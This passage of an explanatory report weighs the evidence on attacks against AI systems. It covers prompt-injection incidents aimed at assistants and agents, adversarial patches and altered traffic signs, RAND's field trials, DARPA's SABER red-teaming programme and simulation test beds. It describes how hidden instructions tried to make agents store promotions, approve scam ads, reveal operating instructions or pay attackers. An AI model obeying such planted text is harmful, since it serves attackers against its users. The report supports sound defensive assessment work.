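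Some attempts come from ordinary businesses. In a 60-day review of links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using 50 distinct prompts to try to plant promotional instructions in the memory of AI assistants. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A reader who clicked one would get the summary, but the prompt would also instruct the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools made the trick easy to copy. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour.

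Others are plainly criminal. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a real ad-checking system. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August.

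To find out how common these attempts are, Google searched an archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. It reported in April 2026 that most were pranks, attempts to win recommendations, or efforts to keep AI away from a site. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and attackers did not seem to be using the better methods researchers had already published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were. The archive also leaves out most social media.

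One attempt came from a supplier. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer's AI agent sent ordinary requests to Alibaba's cloud service, which replied with instructions to provide the computer's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba said in December that it was trying to stop suspected automated abuse and would no longer return such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied. A red team that planted hostile text only on unfamiliar websites would not have tested for this, because the text came from a service the user was paying for.

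#### Demonstrations

Successful attacks by researchers belong in a separate category from crimes. In July 2026, for example, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Such work shows that an attack is possible, but researchers choose their targets and publish what works, so the number of demonstrations is weak evidence of the number of crimes.

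### From a weakness to a risk

A weakness becomes a risk only if someone has a reason to exploit it. Bastian's claim about well-resourced adversaries concerns what they can do. Google says that attackers weigh the resources an attack requires against its benefits, and that prompt injection used to gain them little because hijacked systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable. RAND's work, discussed in the next section, gives reasons to doubt that many of the laboratory attacks on military systems would be practical.

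None of these recent cases involved subtly altered photographs or corrupted training data, the attacks that take up most of Bastian's briefing. They support testing agents much more strongly than testing image classifiers. But there is older evidence of attacks on face recognition, including the $77 million tax fraud in MITRE's catalogue. Armed forces may also keep their own incidents secret.

Ewbank would add that such attacks are hard to see. That may well be true, but it means that a lack of known incidents isn't evidence for or against her view.

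Her point that attackers need only one weakness also limits what an assessment can show. A system that withstands 39 kinds of attack may still fail against a fortieth. An assessment is therefore more useful for finding faults than for certifying that a system has none, and finding them helps only if someone fixes them. In Cline's case, a researcher found the flaw in time, but the company did not fix it.

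Bastian accepts that some systems don't need much of this attention, but gives no rule for picking them out. A rough one compares the cost of an assessment with the losses it would prevent. Let p be the chance that someone attacks the system during its life, L the loss if they do, r the share of that loss that the assessment would prevent, and C its cost. The assessment is worth paying for if:

p × r × L > C

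An assessment that costs $200,000 and would prevent 80% of a $5 million loss would pay for itself if the chance of an attack were above 5%. For a public chatbot that can reset passwords, the chance is surely higher. For a model that sorts a museum's old photographs, both the chance and the loss are probably too small to justify the expense. Military systems are harder to judge, because the loss could be enormous while the chance depends on an enemy's plans.

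## The case that most laboratory attacks matter little in the field

Sceptics accept that researchers can fool AI systems in a laboratory, but doubt that many adversaries would bother, because someone who wants to hide a vehicle or get a scam past a filter usually has an easier way to do it. If they are right, an assessor who works through a library of published attacks may be running the wrong tests.

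### Knocking over the stop sign

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defending models against altered inputs. Under the rules used in nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen example, typically a picture, and may change it only slightly, often too little for a person to notice. These rules make defences easy to compare, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers would have to obey them. For example, a pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because people watching for free will put up with it.

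A common example in the papers was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind can blow signs over.

The models can still be easy to fool. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for a model that reads handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to produce an error. They argued that researchers had prepared for the wrong attacker. Some defences also made models less accurate on ordinary pictures, which helps an attacker who just submits pictures until the model gets one wrong.

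Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, partly disagreed in the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method, the technique behind Bastian's face-matching test, finds errors very predictably.

### What phishers and spammers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. Many laboratory attacks depend on gradients, which show how each small change to an input would move the model's score. The team searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

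They then went to a security company whose image models detect phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The phishers' tricks, some of them decades old, included changing the style of the imitated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23), cropping the image (20) and leaving out the name (16).

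The authors concede that they cannot be certain how the phishers made these pages. Their sample also contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A page that it misclassified with high confidence would never have joined the queue, so the search could have missed the most successful attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the attackers' preference to cost. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour before a model examines the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, so the repeated querying common in black-box research reveals little. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise object that researchers often study models in isolation from the systems that contain them.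 *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the design of those systems as a defence in its own right.

Researchers may also misjudge how much effort an attack takes, because they usually measure it by counting queries. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries, but it had two people and did not finish until day 42. A contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12.

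The same argument was still current in network defence in 2026. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to evade detection, and most defences against such attacks take a lot of resources for little benefit.

Simple attacks can still do damage, though. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers got phishing emails past both traditional and AI-based filters by hiding harmless text in them. Defenders therefore still have good reason to assess their systems, and to start with simple tricks.

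### How much an attacker needs to know

The fullest version of the sceptics' case is military. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined two sides. Blue uses AI to search camera footage, radar images and intercepted communications for a valuable target, and Red wants to keep it hidden.

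The study left out attacks in which Red alters data inside Blue's network. Those require a cyberattack first, and an intruder who had got that far could do something more destructive. Similarly, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

RAND's first experiment measured how much Red gains from knowing about Blue's model. The researchers trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it was right 73% of the time. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, using a proxy model when Red did not have Blue's weights.

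| What Red knew | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Neither training data nor design | 18% |

Random guessing among ten categories would score 10%, so even the least informed attacker left Blue with a model hardly better than chance.

This result complicates the sceptics' case. One of the study's key findings is that attacks are hard to carry out partly because of "high knowledge requirements", yet Red did only ten percentage points worse when it knew nothing about Blue's system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy of either 8% or 18% would be low enough to disrupt Blue's operations. They still advise Blue to protect its weights and training data, though they concede in a note that these details gave Red only a minor advantage in their own test.

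The result may exaggerate how well such attacks transfer. The pictures in the collection are very similar, so Red's proxy may have closely resembled Blue's model. Zhang and colleagues blurred Red's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, and Blue's accuracy rose only to 20%, but real sensors and targets could differ far more. Red could also alter every pixel of a digital image, which an attacker can't do to a real vehicle in the field.

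Two possible defences had serious drawbacks. Blue could split its training data among several models and keep some in reserve in case Red stole the one in use. But under the black-box attack, models each trained on a third of the data scored only 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. Shuffling the pixels in a way that Red would find hard to copy made the attacks much less effective, but also reduced ordinary accuracy by 20%.

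### A Jeep in the desert

The sceptics' case is stronger for attacks tried outdoors. RAND's team drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns, known as adversarial patches, to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They had designed the patches to fool three detection models, with complete knowledge of each one. In a digital rehearsal, they pasted the patches into image files, and detection fell to nearly zero for all three models.

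The printed patches could make a model mark the Jeep as two separate objects, but above roughly 100 feet the camera no longer captured the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Red would plausibly need patches at least the size of a football field to counter surveillance from realistic distances. A moving vehicle could not carry patches that large. Red also has no control over the angle or zoom of Blue's camera.

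The 100-foot figure applies only to this camera and these patches. A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers in the image, so a longer lens would make the same patch effective from farther away. But it would also give the detector a better view of the Jeep, and detecting the Jeep apparently took less detail than hiding it with a patch.

The models were not ideal for the test, since none had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The study also gives no detection rates for the printed patches, so it is hard to tell how well they worked below 100 feet.

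### The 3.3-second estimate

Video gives Blue many chances to spot a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even if a patch on a moving vehicle worked 99% of the time, Blue would still recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a clever program to track it. The calculation assumes 30 frames per second and a 1% chance of recognition in each frame:

1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 frames between recognitions, on average

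100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 seconds

On the same assumptions, the chance that Blue misses the vehicle in all 300 frames of a ten-second clip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

According to a note in the study, the estimate assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that failure in one frame makes failure in the next no more likely. This is doubtful, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene from the same angle, distance and light. Suppose a drone films for 1,000 seconds, and every frame in which the vehicle is recognised falls within one ten-second stretch as the drone passes overhead. The average is still one recognition every 3.3 seconds, but Blue could lose the vehicle for up to 990 seconds. The patch might also work in every frame of 99 flights and fail throughout the hundredth.

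If the detector also falsely reports a vehicle in 1% of frames of empty desert, a hidden Jeep and empty desert will produce the same number of reports. The tracking program would have to tell them apart by checking whether the reports lie along a path a vehicle could have driven.

### Radar, sound and combined sensors

RAND ran its radar test entirely on a computer. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from echoes collected along a flight path, and metal corner reflectors show up in it as bright spots. The researchers added the simulated reflection of a one-foot reflector to each vehicle in a set of radar images. The model's mean average precision, a score for both locating and identifying vehicles, fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought its score back up to 56%.

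So Blue can fix this weakness once it knows about it, and much of RAND's advice concerns how quickly Blue can notice and respond to an attack. But Red could then use larger reflectors, or more of them. The study did not test the retrained model against those, and its authors expect that big enough reflectors could obscure a whole scene. They still consider reflectors a poor way to hide, because bright spots suggest man-made objects and invite a closer look.

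The audio test compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones on a model that identified Mandarin speakers from recordings with 82% accuracy. A calculated alteration that listeners cannot hear reduced accuracy to 70%, plain static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. This fits the sceptics' view that crude methods are often better, but the comparison favoured those methods because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. Zhang and colleagues also cite a newer attack on speaker recognition that worked 70–100% of the time when played through the air in a laboratory. They say attacks on speech systems could be approaching practical use.

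The main recommendation is to combine sensors. A painted pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar, and defeating three kinds of sensor at once is much harder for an enemy. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues use a fatal accident that involved no attacker to show why a majority vote among sensors may not be enough. In 2018 an Uber test car equipped with cameras, radar and laser ranging struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded her movement history each time, so it had too little data to predict that she would cross the car's path. According to RAND, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. The study recommends that systems keep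 tracking an object even when its label changes.

### Altered signs on commercial cars

Researchers have since tested attacks on commercial products. An early paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues checked whether such results apply more widely.

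The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands and put altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. They used three published methods for hiding a sign from a model, each with two proxy models. Not every car reads both types of sign, so there were 30 combinations of sign, car, method and proxy. They did three drives for each combination.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

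The average understates the danger to one of the cars. Both successes involved the stop sign on the same model, where two of the six altered signs worked every time. An attacker with access to that model could try all six in an afternoon and keep one that worked, but putting up a sign on a public road would fool few of the cars that passed. The tests also took place in bright sun at 5 mph, so they don't cover faster driving or bad weather.

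Wang and colleagues think that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If x is the chance of success at each moment and there are m moments, the overall chances are:

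hiding a sign: xᵐ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x at 50% and five moments, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and a false sign about 97%.

Memory can't explain all the results on the car park roof, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The formulas also share a weakness with RAND's estimate, in that they treat the moments as independent. When the team tested one hiding method against a model it had full access to, the method worked 10% of the time at five to ten metres and 100% of the time at 25 to 30 metres. Detection failures that cluster by distance like this would leave long stretches of a drone's video in which the object goes undetected.

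### Decoys and text

RAND studied only attempts to hide. It left out decoys because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference, although in its scenario Red could use decoys to overwhelm the people who review Blue's detections. Decoys may be easier than hiding. Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to printed signs they had tested outdoors against six research models. For signs made by one published method, the success rate was 12.4% for hiding a real sign and 64.2% for producing a false one.

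A system that reports a target after one good frame, or using only one sensor, is hard to hide from but easy to trick with a decoy. Requiring several sensors to agree makes decoys less effective but hiding easier. Zhang and colleagues note that false targets at least give Blue examples for retraining. An effective decoy need not involve any calculation. The Red commander in the Gobi Desert exercise used dummy guns and imitation signals, as the sceptics would have predicted.

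The case is weakest for language models, which RAND's experiments did not cover. The patches on the Jeep failed because their pattern had to survive distance, camera angle and a lens, but an email or web page can reach a language model exactly as the attacker wrote it. The attacker also may not need a proxy model or a gradient, since plain instructions are sometimes enough, as they were with Meta's support assistant.

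The AI Incident Database, which Apruzzese and colleagues searched in 2022, now includes such cases. In *Incident 1016*, people reportedly jailbroke Lovable, a service for building web apps, and used it to create and host phishing pages. RAND has widened its coverage too, and *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) includes language models among the systems that need defending. Controls around a model may still stop an attack that gets past the model. But if attackers choose the easiest method that works, as the sceptics say, many will first try typing a few sentences to the model.

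## The case that only field tests of whole systems can show the risk

DARPA's SABER programme is based on the premise that nobody has tested whole military systems under realistic conditions, so the risk is, in DARPA's words, "largely unknown". This premise supports neither the sceptics nor Bastian's 2022 briefing, although Bastian manages the programme.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announced the programme, points out that most demonstrations of attacks have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. Bastian's solicitation, which invited companies to bid, calls these results an upper bound on how well attacks work. Outside the laboratory, an attacker has to learn about the model, get something in front of its sensor, and hope that the model's mistake affects the mission.

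Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of learning enough about a model, then a 60% chance of getting an altered object into view, then a 90% chance of fooling the model, and that the mistake spoils the mission 40% of the time. The chance that the whole attack works is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 11%

These figures are invented, but a laboratory test typically measures only the 90%.

However, the upper bound applies to one attack on one model, and the risk to a whole system could be larger. In the announcement, Bastian worries most that an adversary could combine several methods. For example, an intruder on a network might learn enough about a model to design a much better disguise. Interviewed for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that testing had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

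Overestimating the risk can also do harm. According to the solicitation, laboratory results may make the military less willing to adopt useful AI. In RAND's drone trial, printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet, which supports DARPA's doubts about laboratory results. But the trial tested detection models on their own, not a vehicle or weapon that depended on them.

### The cyber tests DARPA took as a model

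The Pentagon has long had a set sequence for testing whether a system can withstand ordinary cyberattacks. Bastian's slides list six phases from a 2020 guidebook:

1. Understand the security requirements.
2. Characterise the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could get in.
3. Look for weaknesses cooperatively during development.
4. Attack the system as an adversary would, still during development.
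5. Assess the system cooperatively in its operational setting.
6. Send in a red team to attack it there.

In a cooperative test, the people responsible for a system let the testers examine it openly. An army unit could hold such a test by giving testers full access to a vehicle, even if the company that made its vision software refused to help. DOT&E (2014), guidance from the Pentagon's director of operational testing, says the fifth phase should describe the system's security as a whole and, where necessary, replace the reconnaissance an attacker would do. This saves time, since a real enemy may study a system for months before attacking it.

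Bastian's slides show only rough versions of the first three phases for AI and nothing for the rest. According to the slides, the Pentagon lacks adequate tools, tested procedures, a suitable test range and proper certification guidelines for an AI red team.

The cyber sequence has since changed. DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, announced plans to retire the six phases. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) that took effect in February, instead describes a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting, in which testers are to find a weakness, have it fixed and test again. The manual still combines cooperative and adversarial methods and does not replace operational testing, so it keeps the principle DARPA wants to copy.

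### Existing rules for testing military AI

According to Bastian's slides, operational AI red-teaming "does not exist". That may be true in practice, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect three months before the slides appeared, already required something similar. Under the manual, survivability tests of AI-enabled systems must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Interrogation here means questioning a system to get information out of it.

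The manual also requires programme managers to give testers access to training data and technical specifications. Testers must keep some test data hidden from the developers so that nobody can tune a model to pass. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not yet mature.

The manual's one-line requirement to use counter-AI techniques does not specify how strong the attacks should be, how much the attackers should know, or what result would count as a failure. SABER could supply the missing method, and its intended users include the office that issued the manual.

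The department has also published guidebooks on testing during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) came out in February 2025, and one on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed that September.

Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, argues in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a serious gap remains because AI security rules and operational testing proceed separately. A December 2025 law gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for AI, but did not add attacks to the existing test process. A system could therefore perform well in operational tests and still be easy for an adversary to fool.

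Courtney says that neither the law nor the 2024 manual makes red-teaming a formal phase of testing an AI model. The manual has a line on counter-AI techniques, which weakens this argument, but that line concerns survivability tests. Courtney wants a mandatory check earlier, when testers first examine the model.

### The two exercises

SABER is a 24-month programme with two nine-month exercises, one using a self-driving ground vehicle and the other a helicopter-style drone. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline, then begins using contractors' new tools in later experiments.

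The ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain to a destination while the red team tries to slow it down. According to Bastian's solicitation, the vehicle is expected to carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The drone has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission while the red team tries to make it fail. The drone's developers are adding AI so that it can keep going when jamming cuts its link to the operator. Because an attack counts only if it makes the AI fail, the red team may not directly take over the vehicle's steering.

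The red team starts without passwords, stolen weights or backdoors planted in advance. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will then vary its access from white-box to hidden-box. In RAND's laboratory test, an attacker who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as one who knew everything. The SABER experiments could show whether this is also true in the field. If it is, keeping a model secret offers little protection.

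The exercises also include a working copy of the process that retrains the models. A prospective bidder asked whether the developers would definitely train on data the red team had corrupted. DARPA promised to test poisoned data but would not guarantee that the developers would train on it, which is realistic because a real attacker has no such guarantee either.

The tests are less realistic in their choice of equipment. The vehicle and drone come from existing government research projects, and DARPA wants systems that could enter service within one to three years. The results will therefore apply to promising prototypes, which may change before soldiers use them.

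#### Is the comparison fair?

Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the latest methods and tools can assess these systems more effectively than one without them. SABER tests this by comparing later experiments with the baseline. But by month nine the red team will have had eight more months to learn how the vehicle behaves, so it might do better even with its old tools. The obvious alternative would be to give two similar teams the same vehicle and only one of them the new tools.

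Conditions will also change, because the slides describe increasingly difficult operating environments for the ground vehicle. Comparing its performance with and without an attack in the same terrain would partly address this, but an attack might also work better because the terrain is harder.

Another concern is that the same government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effect, so it helps to evaluate its own work. However, it has less reason than a contractor to exaggerate the results.

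### How SABER scores a red team

DARPA judges the red team by a single number, R:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the red team slows it to 16 km/h, P is 0.8. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c set how much each factor matters and add up to 1.

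A higher R means a more effective red team. The lowest possible score is 1, for an attack that does no damage and takes the maximum time and money. DARPA wants the score to be 10% above the baseline by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine.

Here are three invented results with equal weights:

| Result | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.07 |
| More damage, less time and money | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.50 |
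| Same damage, much less time and money | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.50 |

Both later results meet the 40% target, but in one the vehicle is no slower than at the start. A commander who saw only the score could not tell whether attacks had become more harmful or just cheaper.

Counting time and cost makes sense because, as the sceptics point out, attackers tend to choose the easiest method that works. An easy attack may therefore be a bigger threat than a slightly more damaging one that takes months to prepare. Still, publishing P, T and C alongside R would be much more informative than publishing R alone.

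R also depends on the scaling. An attack that takes six days has a T of 0.6 if the maximum time is ten days, but 0.3 if the maximum is 20, which raises R in the bottom row of the table from 1.50 to 1.76. DARPA plans to settle the scaling after each exercise's baseline experiment and may also change the weights between exercises, so the drone's score shouldn't be compared with the vehicle's.

Bastian's slides present 1/R as a proxy for operational security risk, but it falls as attacks become more effective, when the risk should rise. It also leaves out how likely an enemy is to attack and how much harm a failed mission would do. Two drones could have the same score even if one delivers spare parts and the other chooses targets.

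P can also miss important failures. If an attack sent the ground vehicle to the wrong place at full speed, its average speed would still look normal.

#### Small samples

A week leaves limited time for repeat runs, especially if testers want to vary access, weather and terrain. If the drone completes 10 of 20 missions under attack, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%, by a standard statistical estimate.

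If the drone never fails without an attack, P equals that success rate. With T at 0.7 and C at 0.8, as in the middle row of the table, R could then be from 1.35 to 1.69, which is 26% to 57% above a baseline of 1.07. Even if the baseline is exact, the team could not be sure that it had met the 40% target.

### What a field result would mean

If a red team with no inside knowledge stops a vehicle in realistic conditions, the weakness clearly matters. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because an enemy with more time, money or skill might succeed. A field test with restricted access is therefore closer to a lower bound on what an enemy could do, while DARPA treats a laboratory test as an upper bound. The size of the gap between the two might be the most useful finding.

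DARPA also hopes to learn about systems other than the two it tests. Bastian argues in the slides that the vehicle and the drone differ enough in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement that methods that work on both would apply to new systems. That is plausible for testing methods, but much less so for risk measurements. If an attack slowed this vehicle by 40%, testers would have good reason to try it on another vehicle, but they could not predict the result.

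#### What SABER leaves out

DARPA said in answer to a bidder's question that SABER covers only discriminative AI, not language models or other large general-purpose models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry's red teams concentrate on generative AI and neglect the older kind of machine learning used in battlefield systems. SABER can help fill that gap, but its results will provide little evidence about the hijacking of chatbots and agents, which accounts for most recent attacks on systems in use.

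The programme does not develop defences either. DARPA says that the red team will give feedback to the developers, but that making their systems more robust is out of scope. SABER might therefore show that an attack works without showing whether a simple change would stop it.

Outsiders may not be able to check the findings, because DARPA must approve any publication in advance and participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance. Secrecy is understandable when an enemy could learn from a report how to stop a drone. But classified results would do little to settle the public dispute over laboratory attacks.

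### Progress in 2026

DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but the publicly known contracts date from 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. Bastian's programme also awarded Lockheed Martin $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests.

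HigherGov (2026), a website that tracks government contracts, lists 51 bids for the work and a contract period from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the programme has kept to its original schedule since February, the ground vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and will end around February 2027. The drone exercise would then run from March to November 2027. Neither exercise has any known public results.

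By then, military AI may have changed considerably. In January 2026 the defence secretary ordered the department to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release, according to Courtney. That order is aimed at commercial suppliers, whose models are mostly unlike the small ones in SABER, but any model can change when its developers retrain it. Testers cannot repeat a nine-month exercise after every update. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires programme managers to decide in advance which changes to a system will trigger new operational tests, but leaves the criteria to them.

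## Whether simulated data can stand in for the field

Simulation lets assessors run far more tests for far less money than field exercises such as SABER's, but the results are useful only if they also hold in the field.

Some systems hardly need simulation. An assessor can test a spam filter by sending it hostile emails, because a test email is the same kind of file that an attacker would send. A drone's camera is harder to test. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a painted pattern hides a lorry at six distances, from eight angles, in five kinds of weather and at four times of day. That makes 960 combinations, and photographing each one with and without the pattern takes 1,920 pictures. For every picture, the lorry and the drone have to be in position in the right weather and at the right time of day. Testing a self-driving car may also be dangerous, because a successful attack could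 cause a crash.

### How a simulated test works

Much of the public work on cameras uses CARLA, a free driving simulator built on a video game engine. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that uses CARLA to produce test pictures. The assessor chooses a simulated town, adds vehicles and pedestrians, and mounts a camera, radar or lidar on a post or a car. A configuration file sets the sun, fog, rain and camera movement. The simulator then computes what the sensor would record. Because the simulator placed every object, it can label them all without human help.

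Next the assessor adds the hostile pattern. The quickest way is to paste it onto the finished picture, but a pasted pattern stays bright even where the pavement around it is in shadow. Liu and colleagues instead put the pattern on a surface inside the simulated scene, where shadows, reflections and the camera affect it as they affect everything else. The assessor then runs the model on two sets of pictures that differ only in the pattern and compares the scores. A third set with a random pattern is a useful control, because any large, bright object might affect the model's score.

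Simulation is especially good at exposing a defence's hidden assumptions, because the assessor can change one condition at a time. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that removes the background of a video to eliminate any hostile pattern on a wall. It worked while the camera stood still, but was largely ineffective once the camera moved slightly. They only had to change the configuration file in the CARLA simulator to find this out, whereas outdoors they would have had to restage the whole scene.

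Assessors can simulate network traffic in a similar way. They set up virtual computers, run scripts that imitate staff reading email and moving files, and add an intruder whose actions they can label because they launched them. To test whether an intruder can corrupt a detector's baseline for normal traffic, they could train one copy on clean traffic and another on traffic containing the intruder's odd behaviour, then run both on the same intrusion. Bastian notes that network data evolves quickly, so assessors need to keep collecting or generating it. If the scripted staff behave more regularly than real people, an intruder will stand out more than on a real network, and the detector will look better than it is.

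### GARD and its test bed

DARPA invested in simulated testing through an earlier programme, GARD. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out 48 months of work on defences against broad classes of attack. It stressed physical attacks because they defeat defences that protect only images already inside the system. It also asked for tests based on scenarios that specify a task and the attacker's goal and access. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced the free release of the programme's tools, including a virtual test bed called Armory.

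Armory's *Scenarios* describes 165 simulated driving pictures, each with a green screen where the assessor inserts a hostile patch. The software adjusts the patch's colours to suit the lighting. The table shows results for undefended models on simulated data of this kind. The detection scores, from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, are mean average precision. The tracking score measures how well the model's box overlaps the pedestrian. All scores run from 0 to 1.

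| Task | Test size | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level detection, ordinary camera | 20 images | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Street-level detection, camera and depth sensor | 20 images | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Overhead detection, ordinary camera | 15 images | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Overhead detection, camera and depth sensor | 15 images | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Tracking a pedestrian | 20 videos | 0.59 | 0.18 |

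In the overhead camera test, the patch raised the share of objects that the model missed from 42% to 81%, and increased false detections from 3.6 to 54.1 per image. An assessor who counted only missed objects would have overlooked the increase in false detections.

A weak defence can also be worse than none. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which covers tracking several objects at once, compressing the images as a defence lowered the tracker's score on clean video from 0.55 to 0.42. Under a patch attack, the tracker scored 0.48 without the defence and 0.34 with it.

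GARD also had *APRICOT*, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. A later set, DAPRICOT, imitates it with simulated scenes. In Armory's tests, the strongest attack on DAPRICOT made the model detect the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time and scored 0.91 for mean average precision. The patches in APRICOT scored only 0.057 on a similar measure.

The difference may not be due only to the gap between simulation and reality, because the two tests also differ in other ways. The DAPRICOT attackers could fit new patches to the model under test, whereas the APRICOT patches were already printed and had been designed to attack three different models. So although GARD had both simulated and real data, these results don't compare the two directly.

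### Ten scenes in a simulated city

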